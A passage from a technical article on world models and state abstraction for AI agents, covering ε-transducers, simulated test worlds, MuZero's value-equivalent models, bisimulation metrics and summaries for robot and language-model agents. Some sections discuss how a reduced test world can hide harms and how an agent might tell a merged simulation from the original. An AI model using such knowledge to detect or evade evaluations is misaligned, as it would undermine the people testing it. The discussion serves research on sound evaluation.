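The disadvantage is that a simulator can't enter a state with probability −1, so it can't generate a history of the simulated world. It could still generate outcomes by tracking all three weights and calculating each outcome's probability from them. But the weights take five values, one for each mark, so the simulator would again distinguish five situations.

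The states are also hard to interpret. For mark 5, the model puts half its weight on state 2 and half on state 3, so it represents an envelope whose cards always match as a mixture of two envelopes whose cards never match. The predictions are still right because the robot sees only one card. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) notes that the smallest models of this linear kind are unique only up to a change of coordinates. A tester could therefore replace the three states with other combinations of them and get the same predictions.

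### The ε-transducer

The models of the deck so far contain facts the robot could not know, such as the order of the colours just after a shuffle. A predictive model contains no information about future outcomes beyond what past actions and outcomes provide. One such model stores the whole history of actions and outcomes. We can shrink it by merging two histories whenever they give the same probabilities of future outcomes for every sequence of future actions. The result is the ε-transducer, which Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield introduced in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014).

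For the deck, it has 11 states:

| What the robot has seen since the last shuffle | States |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| One card, red or black | 2 |
| Red then black, or black then red | 2 |
| Enough to know the order of all the colours | 6 |

*AI in a vat* says that, for its 13-card deck, the robot only needs to remember how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. But the order also matters, because each card goes to the bottom of the deck and comes up again. The counts would be enough if the robot set each card aside. In the small deck, "red then black" and "black then red" give the same counts, but the fifth turn shows red after the first sequence and black after the second.

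The cells of the ε-transducer are a sufficient summary of the past for predicting the future, rather than for inferring the present state. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes them, for processes without actions, as minimal sufficient statistics for prediction, meaning that no coarser summary predicts as well.

Rosas and colleagues prove that every predictive model with the same interface becomes the ε-transducer once all its bisimilar states are merged. A state of a predictive model must give the same predictions as any history that leads to it, so merging states with equal predictions produces the same cells as merging histories with equal predictions. For example, one agent might track the probabilities of all 24 orders of the deck, and another might remember every colour since the last shuffle, but both models reduce to the same 11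 states.

The ε-transducer describes everything an agent could learn about future outcomes through the interface, so researchers interpreting a particular agent can check how much of that information it represents. Rosas and colleagues cite earlier work that found a related structure inside transformers, the neural networks behind language models.

### Size against interpretability

The ε-transducer is the smallest predictive model, but models that aren't predictive can be much smaller. In the previous section's three-state chain where the past matters, suppose an observer sees only whether the chain is in A or b. The chance of moving to b rises with every step the chain stays in A, approaching a limit without reaching it. The ε-transducer therefore needs a separate state for each number of steps since the chain left b, which makes infinitely many states for a chain that has only three.

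| World | Smallest model with ordinary probabilities | Smallest model with negative weights | ε-transducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-card deck | 6 states | 6 | 11 |
| Envelopes | 4 states | 3 | 5 |
| Three-state chain | 3 states | 3 | Infinitely many |

The model with negative weights has the fewest states, but those states don't describe the world or anyone's knowledge of it. The ε-transducer shows what an agent could know, but it has more states. For simply running tests, the best choice may be the middle option, a model with ordinary probabilities whose states are possible facts about the world.

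*Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that tolerates errors can combine histories with similar futures. In the chain, the tester could use one state for everything after the third step in A, since the remaining probabilities differ by only about 0.01. The interface would then be inexact, and an agent with a long enough record could detect the difference. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) instead divides a large world into linked parts, so a tester can reduce each part separately and connect the results.

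A tester may also want to run the world backwards from a bad result to find its cause. Some transducers don't allow this. For example, if each outcome copies the agent's previous action, the reversed world would have to produce the outcome before reaching the action it copies. Rosas and colleagues show that the tester can still calculate the probabilities of earlier states from the complete record.

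### Fooling only limited agents

A simulated world can be made smaller when the agents tested in it have limited memory and time. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, considers agents with a fixed number of memory nodes and a fixed number of steps. The original Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, gives the smallest machine that recognises a given set of strings. It merges two beginnings of strings if, whatever follows, both are accepted or both are rejected. Nixon merges two histories if every agent in a chosen class would face the same probabilities of later observations after either one. Nixon's theorem is that this gives the unique smallest set of merged histories that works for the whole class, so a class with fewer agents allows more merging.

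One test uses Tiger, a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. At each step the agent can open a door or listen for the tiger, which gives an unreliable clue. The agents in this table have one memory node, so they can't react to what they hear. An agent with a clock can still plan a different action for each step, while one without a clock must repeat the same action:

| Steps | Histories | Merged histories for agents with a clock | Merged histories for agents without a clock |
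|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 16 | 11 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 1,024 | 56 |

For agents with a clock, the saving is almost trivial. All 1,024 full-length histories merge because nothing happens after them, and the 1,023 shorter ones stay separate. Finding the best policy for ten steps also took far longer with the merged model, about 20 minutes compared with about one second for the original.

The simulated world does shrink for agents without a clock. If an agent always listens, the order of the clues doesn't matter, only how many point to each door. That gives 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 cells, plus one for the end. But adding a second memory node can undo this reduction. At four steps, agents without a clock then need 16 cells instead of 11, as many as agents with a clock.

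Merging histories that are only similar saves more. In a rock-collecting task with 257 states, Nixon reports that this made planning over three steps 15 times faster with no measured loss of value. In a grid task, merging reduced 85 histories to four, one for each length from zero to three, and the best policy kept its value. But the agents in that task had one node and no clock, so they could not lose value by forgetting what they had seen.

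A tester also has to choose the class of agents carefully. In one of Nixon's examples, two histories differ only in what the agent sees if it takes action A and then action B. An agent that always takes A, or always takes B, never sees the difference, but one that tosses a coin to choose between them at each step sees it a quarter of the time. A tester who tried only the first two agents would merge the histories, and the coin-tossing agent could then tell the merged world from the original.

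The theorem's proof also has a gap. Nixon's histories list only observations, but the same observations can mean different things after different actions. The proof works only if the histories include the actions too.

### Harms that the outcomes leave out

The guarantee in *AI in a vat* covers a very wide range of goals, but only those defined on the listed actions and outcomes. Suppose a tester evaluates a cleaning robot that can use water or a solvent, and the listed outcomes are the robot's camera image and its battery level. The solvent makes people in the next room ill, but their illness affects neither outcome. The smaller world therefore merges the states "people well" and "people ill", and a robot that uses the solvent every day looks as safe as one that uses water. Testing in the smaller world cannot reveal the harm, even if the full simulation represents it.

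Nixon's theorem has the same limit. It gives an exact guarantee only for goals defined on actions and observations. The usual reward in Tiger depends on where the tiger is, so Nixon gives only an approximate bound for it, which is too loose to be informative.

The tester can fix this by adding the harm to the list of outcomes. The agent doesn't have to see the harm, since the guarantee still holds if the agent's policy ignores part of the record. But a longer list of outcomes can require a larger model. If the tester of the envelope robot also records whether the two cards match, the smallest model with negative weights grows from three states to four. The larger model can no longer represent a matching pair as a mixture of pairs that don't match.

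To do this, the tester has to think of the harm in advance. An exact reduction does protect against unforeseen harms if they could eventually change some outcome. For example, if an ill person might complain to the robot a month later, the states with and without the illness have different futures, so the reduction keeps them separate. A reduced world that only has to look the same to agents as the original for ten steps would still merge them if the complaint could not come before step 11.

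## MuZero and models trained only to predict value

A tester who doesn't know an agent's goals has to preserve every outcome the agent could observe, but an agent that learns a model for its own use has only one goal and can often ignore most of those outcomes. MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, is the classic test case. Its model only has to predict rewards, values and good moves, not what the agent will see.

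MuZero plans with a model learned from experience instead of the real rules of each game, which its predecessor AlphaZero used. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games.

### How the model works

MuZero's model consists of three functions, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how one neural network learns all of them together:

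- The representation function turns the current observation, such as a screen image, into a list of numbers called a latent state.
- The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and gives the next latent state and a predicted reward.
- The prediction function takes a latent state and gives an estimate of its value and a probability for each action. These probabilities are the policy prior.

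Many other learned models also have a decoder, which reconstructs the observation from the latent state. MuZero has none.

To train the model, MuZero takes a short stretch of real play and encodes only its first observation. It then applies the dynamics function once for each action the agent actually took, and compares the predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ_k (reward error + value error + policy error at step k)

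The target for the reward is the real reward, and the target for the policy is how often MuZero's search tried each action. The target for the value combines the next n real rewards with the search's estimate v of the value n steps later:

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n−1} + γ^n v

If the background colour of a game never affects the score, the network can give two screens that differ only in that colour the same latent state without increasing the loss. Training doesn't require this coarse-graining, though, so the latent state may still contain the colour.

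The loss also doesn't require an imagined latent state to match the one the encoder would produce from the real screen at the same time step. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which the two states differed considerably.

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations inside the model. At each latent state z, a simulation takes the action with the highest score

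Q(z,a) + c × π(a|z) × √N(z) / (1 + N(z,a)).

Q is the action's estimated value so far, π is the policy prior, N counts earlier visits, and c is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for actions with a high prior and few visits. After 16 visits to a state, an untried action gets a bonus of 2.5 if its prior is 0.5, but only 0.05 if its prior is 0.01. The search therefore spends little time on actions with a low prior. MuZero then picks its real move at random, favouring the actions the search tried most.

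### Two different models with the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise condition for a model that is good enough for planning. It uses the Bellman update, which is a step of value iteration with a fixed policy π in place of the best action. Here v can be any function that assigns a number to each state:

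T_π v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

Repeating this update from any starting function eventually gives the value of the policy. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Here is an example adapted from their paper. A van earns 1 each time it ends the day at the depot. It can also end up at a north or a south garage, and from either garage it always returns to the depot the next day. From the depot it can take route A or route B:

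| From the depot | Depot again | North garage | South garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, true model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Route A, second model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Route B, both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Take a discount factor of 0.9 and a function that gives the depot 2 and each garage 1. The updates for route A are:

- True model: 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 2) + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.85
- Second model: 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 2) + 0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.85

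The models agree on every function that gives the two garages the same number. This includes the value function of every policy, because both garages lead straight back to the depot. In both models, always taking route A is worth 6.55 from the depot and always taking route B is worth 6.10. An agent planning with the second model therefore correctly chooses route A, even though the model gives a 0% chance to an outcome that happens 40% of the time.

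### Why more policies and functions leave fewer models

Suppose we add a function that gives the depot 2, the north garage 1 and the south garage 0. The update for route A is 1.76 in the true model and 1.4 in the second, so the second model no longer qualifies. Together, the two functions fix the probabilities of the depot and the north garage, and the south garage gets the remainder, so only the true model qualifies under both.

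Grimm and colleagues derive a general limit on how much freedom is left when the rewards are known. A table of transition probabilities has |S|²|A| entries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Each pair of a policy and a function adds one equation per state. With m policies and k functions, the number of dimensions in which an acceptable model can still vary is therefore at most

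|S| (|S||A| − mk).

The policies and functions must be linearly independent, since a combination of existing ones adds no new restriction. For policies, the combination can differ from state to state, so "always A" and "always B" cover every policy that mixes the two routes. With these two policies and the van's three states, the bound is 12 for one function, 6 for two and 0 for three. Two functions were enough above because the probabilities must also add up to 1, a constraint the bound doesn't include.

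In general, the bound reaches zero when m = |A| and k = |S|, leaving only the true model. Requiring value equivalence for every policy and every function therefore rules out any simplification of the dynamics. A simpler model may be possible if equivalence is required only for a smaller set of policies or functions. For instance, if an agent's value estimates are constant within each cell of a coarse-graining, its model needs only the right rewards and the right probabilities of moving between cells.

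### How a maximum-likelihood model can choose worse

The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. If the true model is among the candidates and there is enough data, this works for any goal. But a model with limited capacity will have errors somewhere, and maximum likelihood doesn't take into account which errors matter for the agent's decisions.

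Suppose the van's model can only represent routes that are equally likely to end at the depot and the south garage. The probabilities for each route then have the form

(1 − θ)/2, θ, (1 − θ)/2.

Maximum likelihood sets θ to the true frequency of the north garage. This reproduces route B exactly, but not route A:

| Route A | Depot again | North garage | South garage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
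| Maximum likelihood (θ = 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Value equivalent (θ = 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the maximum-likelihood model, route A returns to the depot with probability 0.3 and route B with probability 0.4. The agent picks route B, which gives a decision loss of 6.55 − 6.10 = 0.45. A value-equivalent model with zero decision loss was available, but maximum likelihood ruled it out because that model assigns the north garage zero probability.

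In Grimm and colleagues' numerical version, route A returns to the depot with probability 0.6, but models of this form can give it a probability of at most 0.5. The closest model still leads the agent to choose route A, while the maximum-likelihood model leads it to choose route B.

They also compared the two methods on a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially when the models had severely limited capacity.

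### Proper value equivalence

The function that ruled out the van's second model is not the value function of any policy, and matching it makes the model more accurate without improving any decision about the depot. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets a weaker requirement. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if, from every state, each policy in the set has the same value in the model as in the real environment.

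The van's second model passes this test for all policies, and so does any other way of dividing the same trips between the garages. A model can therefore be properly value-equivalent without being the true one. In a four-room grid, the researchers found a properly value-equivalent model in which the agent often moved diagonally, although the real grid does not allow diagonal moves.

If a model is properly value equivalent for every deterministic policy, meaning it assigns the correct value to every policy that picks a single action in each state, then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in reality. This holds because at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Leaving out one deterministic policy breaks the guarantee, since that policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it.

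A learner can't check every policy. With 100 states and four actions, there are 4^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^60. Grimm and colleagues prove that a low loss, for a simplified form of MuZero's loss, implies approximate proper value equivalence, assuming that errors in value are not too concentrated in rare states. But the proof covers only the policy that MuZero is currently using to collect data. When they also trained the model on the value functions of past policies, the median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly.

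### Testing MuZero's model on other policies

Jinke He and colleagues tested how far a trained MuZero model is from value equivalence, and how much this matters for planning. They used three tasks without randomness: Cart Pole, a version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained | 30 | 30 | 20 |
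| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Longest horizon in the main value tests | 10 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
| Length of action sequences compared | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning horizon | 16 steps | 128 steps | 32 steps |

(The paper gives 20 Breakout agents in the text, but its list of random seeds has only ten.)

The value error for a sequence of actions is the absolute difference between the discounted sum of the rewards it really earns and the discounted sum of the rewards the model predicts. For example, if three actions in Cart Pole earn 1, 1 and 0 but the model predicts 1, 1 and 1, the error is 0.994 at the paper's discount factor of 0.997. The value error for a policy is the absolute value of the average of the signed differences over the sequences the policy would produce.

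They first tested each model on the policy that had collected its training data. The error was close to zero over one or a few steps but grew with the horizon in all three tasks, even though the horizons were no longer than the stretches of play used in training. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for its own policy.

Next, they evaluated every possible action sequence of the lengths in the table. Cart Pole has two actions and the other tasks have four, so each task has 256 sequences per state. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. This held in all three tasks and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because MuZero's behaviour became less varied.

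A sensible agent would avoid many of these sequences, so He and colleagues also tested the models on policies from other stages of the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors in valuing the better policies that the agent learned later. This is a serious problem for planning, because a search relies on the model's values to identify better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for policies to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three tasks, and accuracy depended more on whether the model and policy came from the same stage.

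### How the policy prior limits the damage

MuZero still plays well with this model. Throughout training, it played substantially better with its full search than when it chose moves directly from the policy prior. But the search also uses a learned value estimate at the end of each simulation, so the improvement might not come from the model.

To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced that estimate with random play inside the model. They ran the search both with the policy prior and with equal prior probabilities for all actions, and repeated both versions with the true model:

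| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prior for all actions | Partly works, but far worse than with the true model | Fails completely | Fails completely |
| MuZero's policy prior | Beats the prior alone, but gains much less than with the true model | Beats the prior alone, but gains much less than with the true model | Improves with more simulations, but doesn't beat the prior alone |

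In AlphaZero, the policy prior mainly speeds up the search by steering it away from bad moves. In MuZero, it also keeps the search among actions that the model can evaluate. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the policy prior, the search stayed closer to MuZero's usual actions, and the model made smaller value errors on the simulated sequences.

The prior that provides this protection also steers the search away from policies very different from the current one. He et al. suggest that the model may help MuZero mostly by improving how the network represents values and policies, and less by finding new plans. Their results come from three fairly simple tasks with MuZero's original losses, and they caution that systems with additional losses might behave differently.

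### Training on more than value

A single reward or value gives a model little information to learn from at each step. He et al. therefore suggest that reconstructing observations, or predicting later latent states, might help a model generalise when data is scarce.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) reports some support for this in simulated robots. On humanoid tasks, the agent achieved almost nothing when its model was trained with a loss based only on value, similar to MuZero's. It did well only after the researchers added a self-predictive loss, which trains the model to predict the latent state that the encoder will produce from the next observation.

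They also found a flaw in MuZero's kind of loss when the model's predictions are random. The expected loss includes the variance of those predictions, so it favours models that vary too little. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. A model that reproduces this has the correct average of 5, but the variance of its predictions adds 25 to the loss. A model that always predicts 3 gets a lower loss even though its average is wrong, because being off by 2 adds only 2² = 4.

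Voelcker and colleagues correct the model's training by drawing several predictions, estimating their variance and subtracting it. The original MuZero avoids this flaw because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the average next value correctly even in a random environment. In the example, such a model would predict a latent state with a value of 5.

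### When the reward changes

Suppose the van's owner installs a charger at the north garage, and the van now earns 1 each time it arrives there instead of at the depot. From the depot, route A is now worth 2.76 and route B is worth 1.30. But in the second model, route A never reaches the north garage, so the agent takes route B and loses 1.46. The maximum-likelihood model, which failed for the old goal, has the right probability of reaching the north garage on both routes, so an agent using it chooses route A.

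*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) describes the same difficulty in learned models. The contents of MuZero's latent states can depend entirely on the rewards used in training. Those rewards only partly determine the latent states of Dreamer models, which also reconstruct observations. A new goal usually requires a new reward predictor, which developers train on new data or on old data relabelled with the new rewards. But if the encoder has merged the two garages into one latent state, no reward predictor that uses only that state can distinguish them.

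Tamassia and colleagues instead make their model predict a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates, and calculate the reward from these alone. If the goal is to reach square (3, 5) and the model predicts the two coordinates independently, the expected reward is P(x = 3) × P(y = 5). The user can change the goal just by changing the numbers. This works only for goals that depend on the chosen properties, and only if the predicted coordinates match the real ones. Training on reward alone may not ensure that match, so the researchers also consider training the model on the true coordinates.

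Another approach is to learn the model before setting any goal. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore out of curiosity or similar motives, then gave them tasks. They compared DreamerV3, which reconstructs observations, with two models that instead match their latent states to the encoder's output. In one experiment, the agents explored with a simulated walking body and then had to stand, walk and run. With camera images, reconstruction worked particularly well for agents that had explored out of curiosity or to visit unfamiliar states. With direct readings from the body, one of the models without reconstruction also transferred well.

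Transfer was harder in Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. Before any practice on the task, the best agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on it. After 500,000 steps of practice, the best agent with a pretrained model scored 15.8 using DreamerV3, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. These results show that models learned without a task reward can be useful for later goals, but none of the three models was trained on value alone, so the study doesn't show how MuZero's model would have compared.

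Training on several goals can also recover some of the information that one goal leaves out. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent's values for enough different goals, or reward functions, determine the environment's transition probabilities. In a finite environment with randomness, this generally takes at least as many goals as there are states. Without randomness, one goal can be enough if every state has a different value, because the value of an action then identifies the state it leads to. In a maze where two squares are equally far from the exit, both have the same value, so the single goal of reaching the exit isn't enough.

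They tested this by extracting transition models from agents that had learned only values. In a four-room grid with deterministic moves, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly. Four goals were enough with wind, and twenty with random teleporting. They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four positions. A policy trained entirely inside the extracted model was close to optimal at reaching particular rotation speeds, although the original agent had never had a goal involving speed.

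The van's values for the depot goal contain no information about how route A's trips divide between the garages, but its values for the depot and charger goals together would determine the division.

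## Testing learned summaries in control tasks, robots and language-model agents

The van has only three states, so we can calculate its decision loss by hand. When a neural network summarizes camera images as a list of numbers, nobody can identify all the states it merges, so researchers have to test whether the summary keeps what the agent needs. The result depends on how they test it.

### Ignoring a distracting background

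A robot's camera records many things irrelevant to its task, such as people walking past. Several groups have tried to make networks ignore such details by training them to estimate bisimulation metrics, so that situations with similar rewards and futures get similar summaries. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested how much this helps. They used 20 simulated control tasks in which the agent reads positions and speeds directly, and 14 in which it sees images. They added random numbers to the readings and put photographs, videos or random pixels behind the simulated body, which gave 370 combinations of task and distraction.

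One study compared five metric-learning methods with two simpler agents. SAC, a standard learning algorithm, learns its summaries from rewards alone. DeepMDP also trains its summaries to predict the reward and the next summary (self-prediction).

Besides the agents' scores, the researchers measured how well each encoder filtered out the distraction:

denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the summaries of two observations that differ only in the distraction. N is the average distance between the summaries of two observations chosen at random. If P is 1 and N is 4, the factor is 0.6. An encoder that ignores the distraction completely has a P of 0, which gives a factor of 1. The same is true of an encoder that records only whether a walking robot is upright. The factor shows whether a summary drops irrelevant detail, but only the agent's score can show whether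 it drops too much.

A metric-learning method called SimSR did best on direct readings. However, SimSR also uses self-prediction and rescales its summaries to a standard length. When Luo and colleagues added a similar rescaling step, layer normalisation, to DeepMDP, it did about as well without any metric. These are average scores out of 1,000:

| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP with layer normalisation | SimSR |
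|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 929 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Turn an object with a finger (easy) | 327 | 955 | 927 |
| Turn an object with a finger (hard) | 168 | 926 | 885 |
| Run on two legs | 348 | 776 | 761 |
| Run on four legs | 381 | 891 | 847 |
| Hop on one leg | 31 | 195 | 234 |

Another metric-learning method, RAP, did best on images, but it ran with the settings in its public code. Luo and colleagues note that one of those settings almost disables the metric.

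They isolated the metric's effect by training a separate encoder on the metric alone while an ordinary SAC agent chose the actions. In six tasks, such encoders filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric to self-prediction generally didn't improve results. Earlier papers had mostly tested these methods with grey videos in the background, which turned out to be barely harder than a plain background.

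### A policy that reacts to irrelevant detail

An exact bisimulation metric is hard to compute because it compares two states under every action, so the five methods compare states only under the agent's current policy. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric always gives a distance of zero to two observations that differ only in irrelevant detail. The policy-dependent version is guaranteed to do so only if the policy also ignores that detail.

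Even under an optimal policy, the policy-dependent metric can separate observations that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Suppose a robot stands at a button, next to a screen that is red or blue and affects nothing. Pressing the button gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the task. Waiting gives nothing now and a reward of 1 at the next step. At a discount factor of 0.9, both choices are worth 0.9, so a policy that presses when the screen is red and waits when it is blue is optimal. But the immediate rewards under this policy are 0.9 and 0, so the metric puts the two observations at least 0.9 apart.

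Policies like this are the exception noted earlier to the rule that a bisimulation preserves action values under every policy. We can adapt a counterexample from Luo and colleagues to the robot. Suppose pressing the button now gives a reward of 1, waiting gives 0, and the task ends either way. The robot still presses on red and waits on blue. One step earlier, it walks up to the button, and the screen's colour does not change. Walking is then worth 0.9 if the screen is red and 0 if it is blue. A summary that omits the colour is an exact bisimulation, but it can assign only one value to walking.

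This doesn't harm an agent looking for the best policy, which is to press the button whatever the colour, but it matters to someone who uses the summary to evaluate a robot that already reacts to the screen. If both colours are equally likely, the summary gives walking an average value of 0.45 and doesn't show that the robot always fails when the screen is blue.

### Predicting well and choosing well

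Self-prediction worked well in these tasks, but good prediction does not guarantee good choices. In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) sorts learned latent states by purpose, such as prediction, control or memory, and argues that researchers should test each one for its own purpose. A summary is sufficient for prediction if it gives the same probabilities of future observations as the full history, and sufficient for control if it preserves the value of each action when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

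A summary can be sufficient for prediction but not for control. Suppose a hospital robot reads the label on a medicine and then seals it in a plain box. The medicine is equally likely to be for ward A or ward B. All later camera images will be the same either way, so a summary can omit the label and still predict them perfectly. But a robot relying on that summary has to guess the ward. If the right delivery is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, it gets 0.5 on average instead of 1.

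A summary can also support correct decisions without predicting everything the robot will see. If the robot remembers only the label and its own position, it can deliver every box correctly, even though it can't predict what will appear on the television screens it passes. MuZero's model likewise does not need to predict images.

A belief state is a summary that gives the probability of each hidden state of the world, given everything the agent has observed. An agent that knows how the world works needs no other summary of its past to predict observations or to calculate optimal values for any reward that depends on the hidden state. But a belief state may be far too large to store.

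Kim warns against treating accurate video prediction as evidence that a model can plan. Using the model for control gives better evidence, especially in tasks where rewards are rare.

Predicting rewards as well as images would make the hospital robot remember the label. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a mask that switches off parts of a latent state. The training objective favours keeping the parts that predict the reward and penalises keeping too many. Their formal definition of the necessary variables includes those that affect the reward directly and those that affect these one step earlier. This can leave out something an agent needs, such as a key that opens a door leading to the goal. The definition includes the robot's position and the door, but not the key. They describe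 the mask as a practical substitute for the formal definition, so it may keep a somewhat different set of variables.

### Robots that can't tell what to do next

In state aliasing, two situations look the same to an agent but need different actions. *IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AliasBench, a test of state aliasing with 12 simulated robot-arm tasks. In one task, the gripper holds a slice of bread, which the robot should put in the pan on the way there and on the plate on the way back. The camera image and the instruction are almost the same in both cases.

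They first checked that the images were hard to tell apart. They used a vision-language model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then found the five images most similar to it from the ambiguous part of the task. On average, 49.7% of these belonged to a situation that needed a different next step. With a second vision-language model, the figure was 51.3%.

They then trained several controllers on 100 demonstrations per task:

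| Information the controller receives | Average success |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 9.0% |
| Current image and the last four | 10.4% |
| Current image and four spread over the last 16 | 28.1% |
| Current image and a memory that merges similar entries (MemoryVLA) | 14.9% |
| Current image and a compact summary of recent images (IntentVLA) | 45.8% |

When MemoryVLA's memory is full, it averages the two most similar neighbouring entries. Lian and colleagues suggest that this may blur the distinction the robot needs, because similar images in this setting often require different actions.

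IntentVLA uses an additional pretrained network to process the recent images, so comparing it with a controller that uses raw images doesn't isolate the effect of the compact summary. IntentVLA also still fails more than half the time, and the success rate can't show whether the summary lacks information or the controller uses it badly.

### Separating missing information from poor use of it

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measure the two separately. They study a controller that decides whether a language model should assist with a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. The controller receives only a few features of the language model's internal activity, not the request itself. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the activity using a small number of active features at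 a time.

Their audit works as follows:

1. List a set of test states, each consisting of a situation, the policy that governs it and the available evidence.
2. Score all three strategies in every state, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).
3. Group the states that give the controller identical input into cells.
4. Find the single strategy with the lowest average loss in each cell.
5. Subtract the average loss when each state gets its own best strategy.

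The result, which they call the information gap, is the decision loss of the controller's input. Training cannot remove it on those scores, because the controller must make the same choice in every state in a cell.

One cell contained these two requests, which had the same policy and the same features:

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| An acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
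| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

A controller that could tell the two requests apart would assist with the legitimate one and refuse the other, for an average loss of 0.05. A controller that must make the same choice for both does best by refusing, for an average loss of 0.3125. The gap for this pair is 0.2625. Li and Shen picked the pair afterwards as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

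Checking pairs of states is not always enough. Suppose asking or assisting is best in one state, asking or refusing in another, and assisting or refusing in a third. Any two states share a best strategy, but no strategy is best in all three. If each mistake adds a loss of 1, even a controller that chooses at random has an expected loss of at least 1/3 in one of the states. Li and Shen prove that, with m strategies, any set of states with no shared best strategy contains a group of at most m states that also has none. With three strategies, an auditor therefore has to check only pairs and triples. They built an artificial example of a conflicting triple, but the candidate they found among natural requests did not hold up in new tests.

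In the main test, two people rated responses from SmolLM2, a small language model. The controller saw two on/off features and the policy. On 96 states from policy areas not used to choose the features, the information gap was 0.117 with one autoencoder and 0.108 with another. Two on/off features have four combinations, enough to identify the best of three strategies, so the loss comes from which distinctions the features make, not from the number of features.

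A test on another model, Qwen2.5, separates the sources of error. Here the controller saw 16 features without the policy, and a language model did the scoring:

| Controller | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Sees the full state | 0.338 |
| Best possible rule using the features | 0.398 |
| Best rule of a simple, restricted kind | 0.444 |
| Rule that training actually produced | 0.466 |

Only the increase from 0.338 to 0.398 comes from missing information. A better controller could avoid more than half of the total loss, which comes from restricting the rules and from imperfect training.

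The scores behind this gap are noisy, however. Human raters saw only one response for each state and strategy, so a single bad response could make a good strategy look poor. Picking the lowest of several noisy scores in each state also makes the full-state controller look better than it is, which can create an apparent gap where none exists. Automatic scores averaged over five responses gave smaller gaps on the same 96 states, 0.046 and 0.043. But the automatic scores often disagreed with the human ones, so this comparison does not directly check the effect of noise.

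### A summary that suits one particular agent

Language-model agents usually reread the full history of their observations and actions before every step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace this history with a short summary. A program φ updates the summary after each step:

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

Here s is the summary, o is the latest observation and a is the previous action. A language model proposes changes to the program, and the researchers test each version by letting the agent attempt tasks with it. They keep versions that shorten the agent's input and retain at least 90% of the success rate it achieves with the full history.

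The agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and never changes, so the summary is sufficient only relative to that agent's policy. Unlike the ideal agent in Blackwell's theorem, a real agent can do better with a summary than with the full history, for instance because a long history distracts it.

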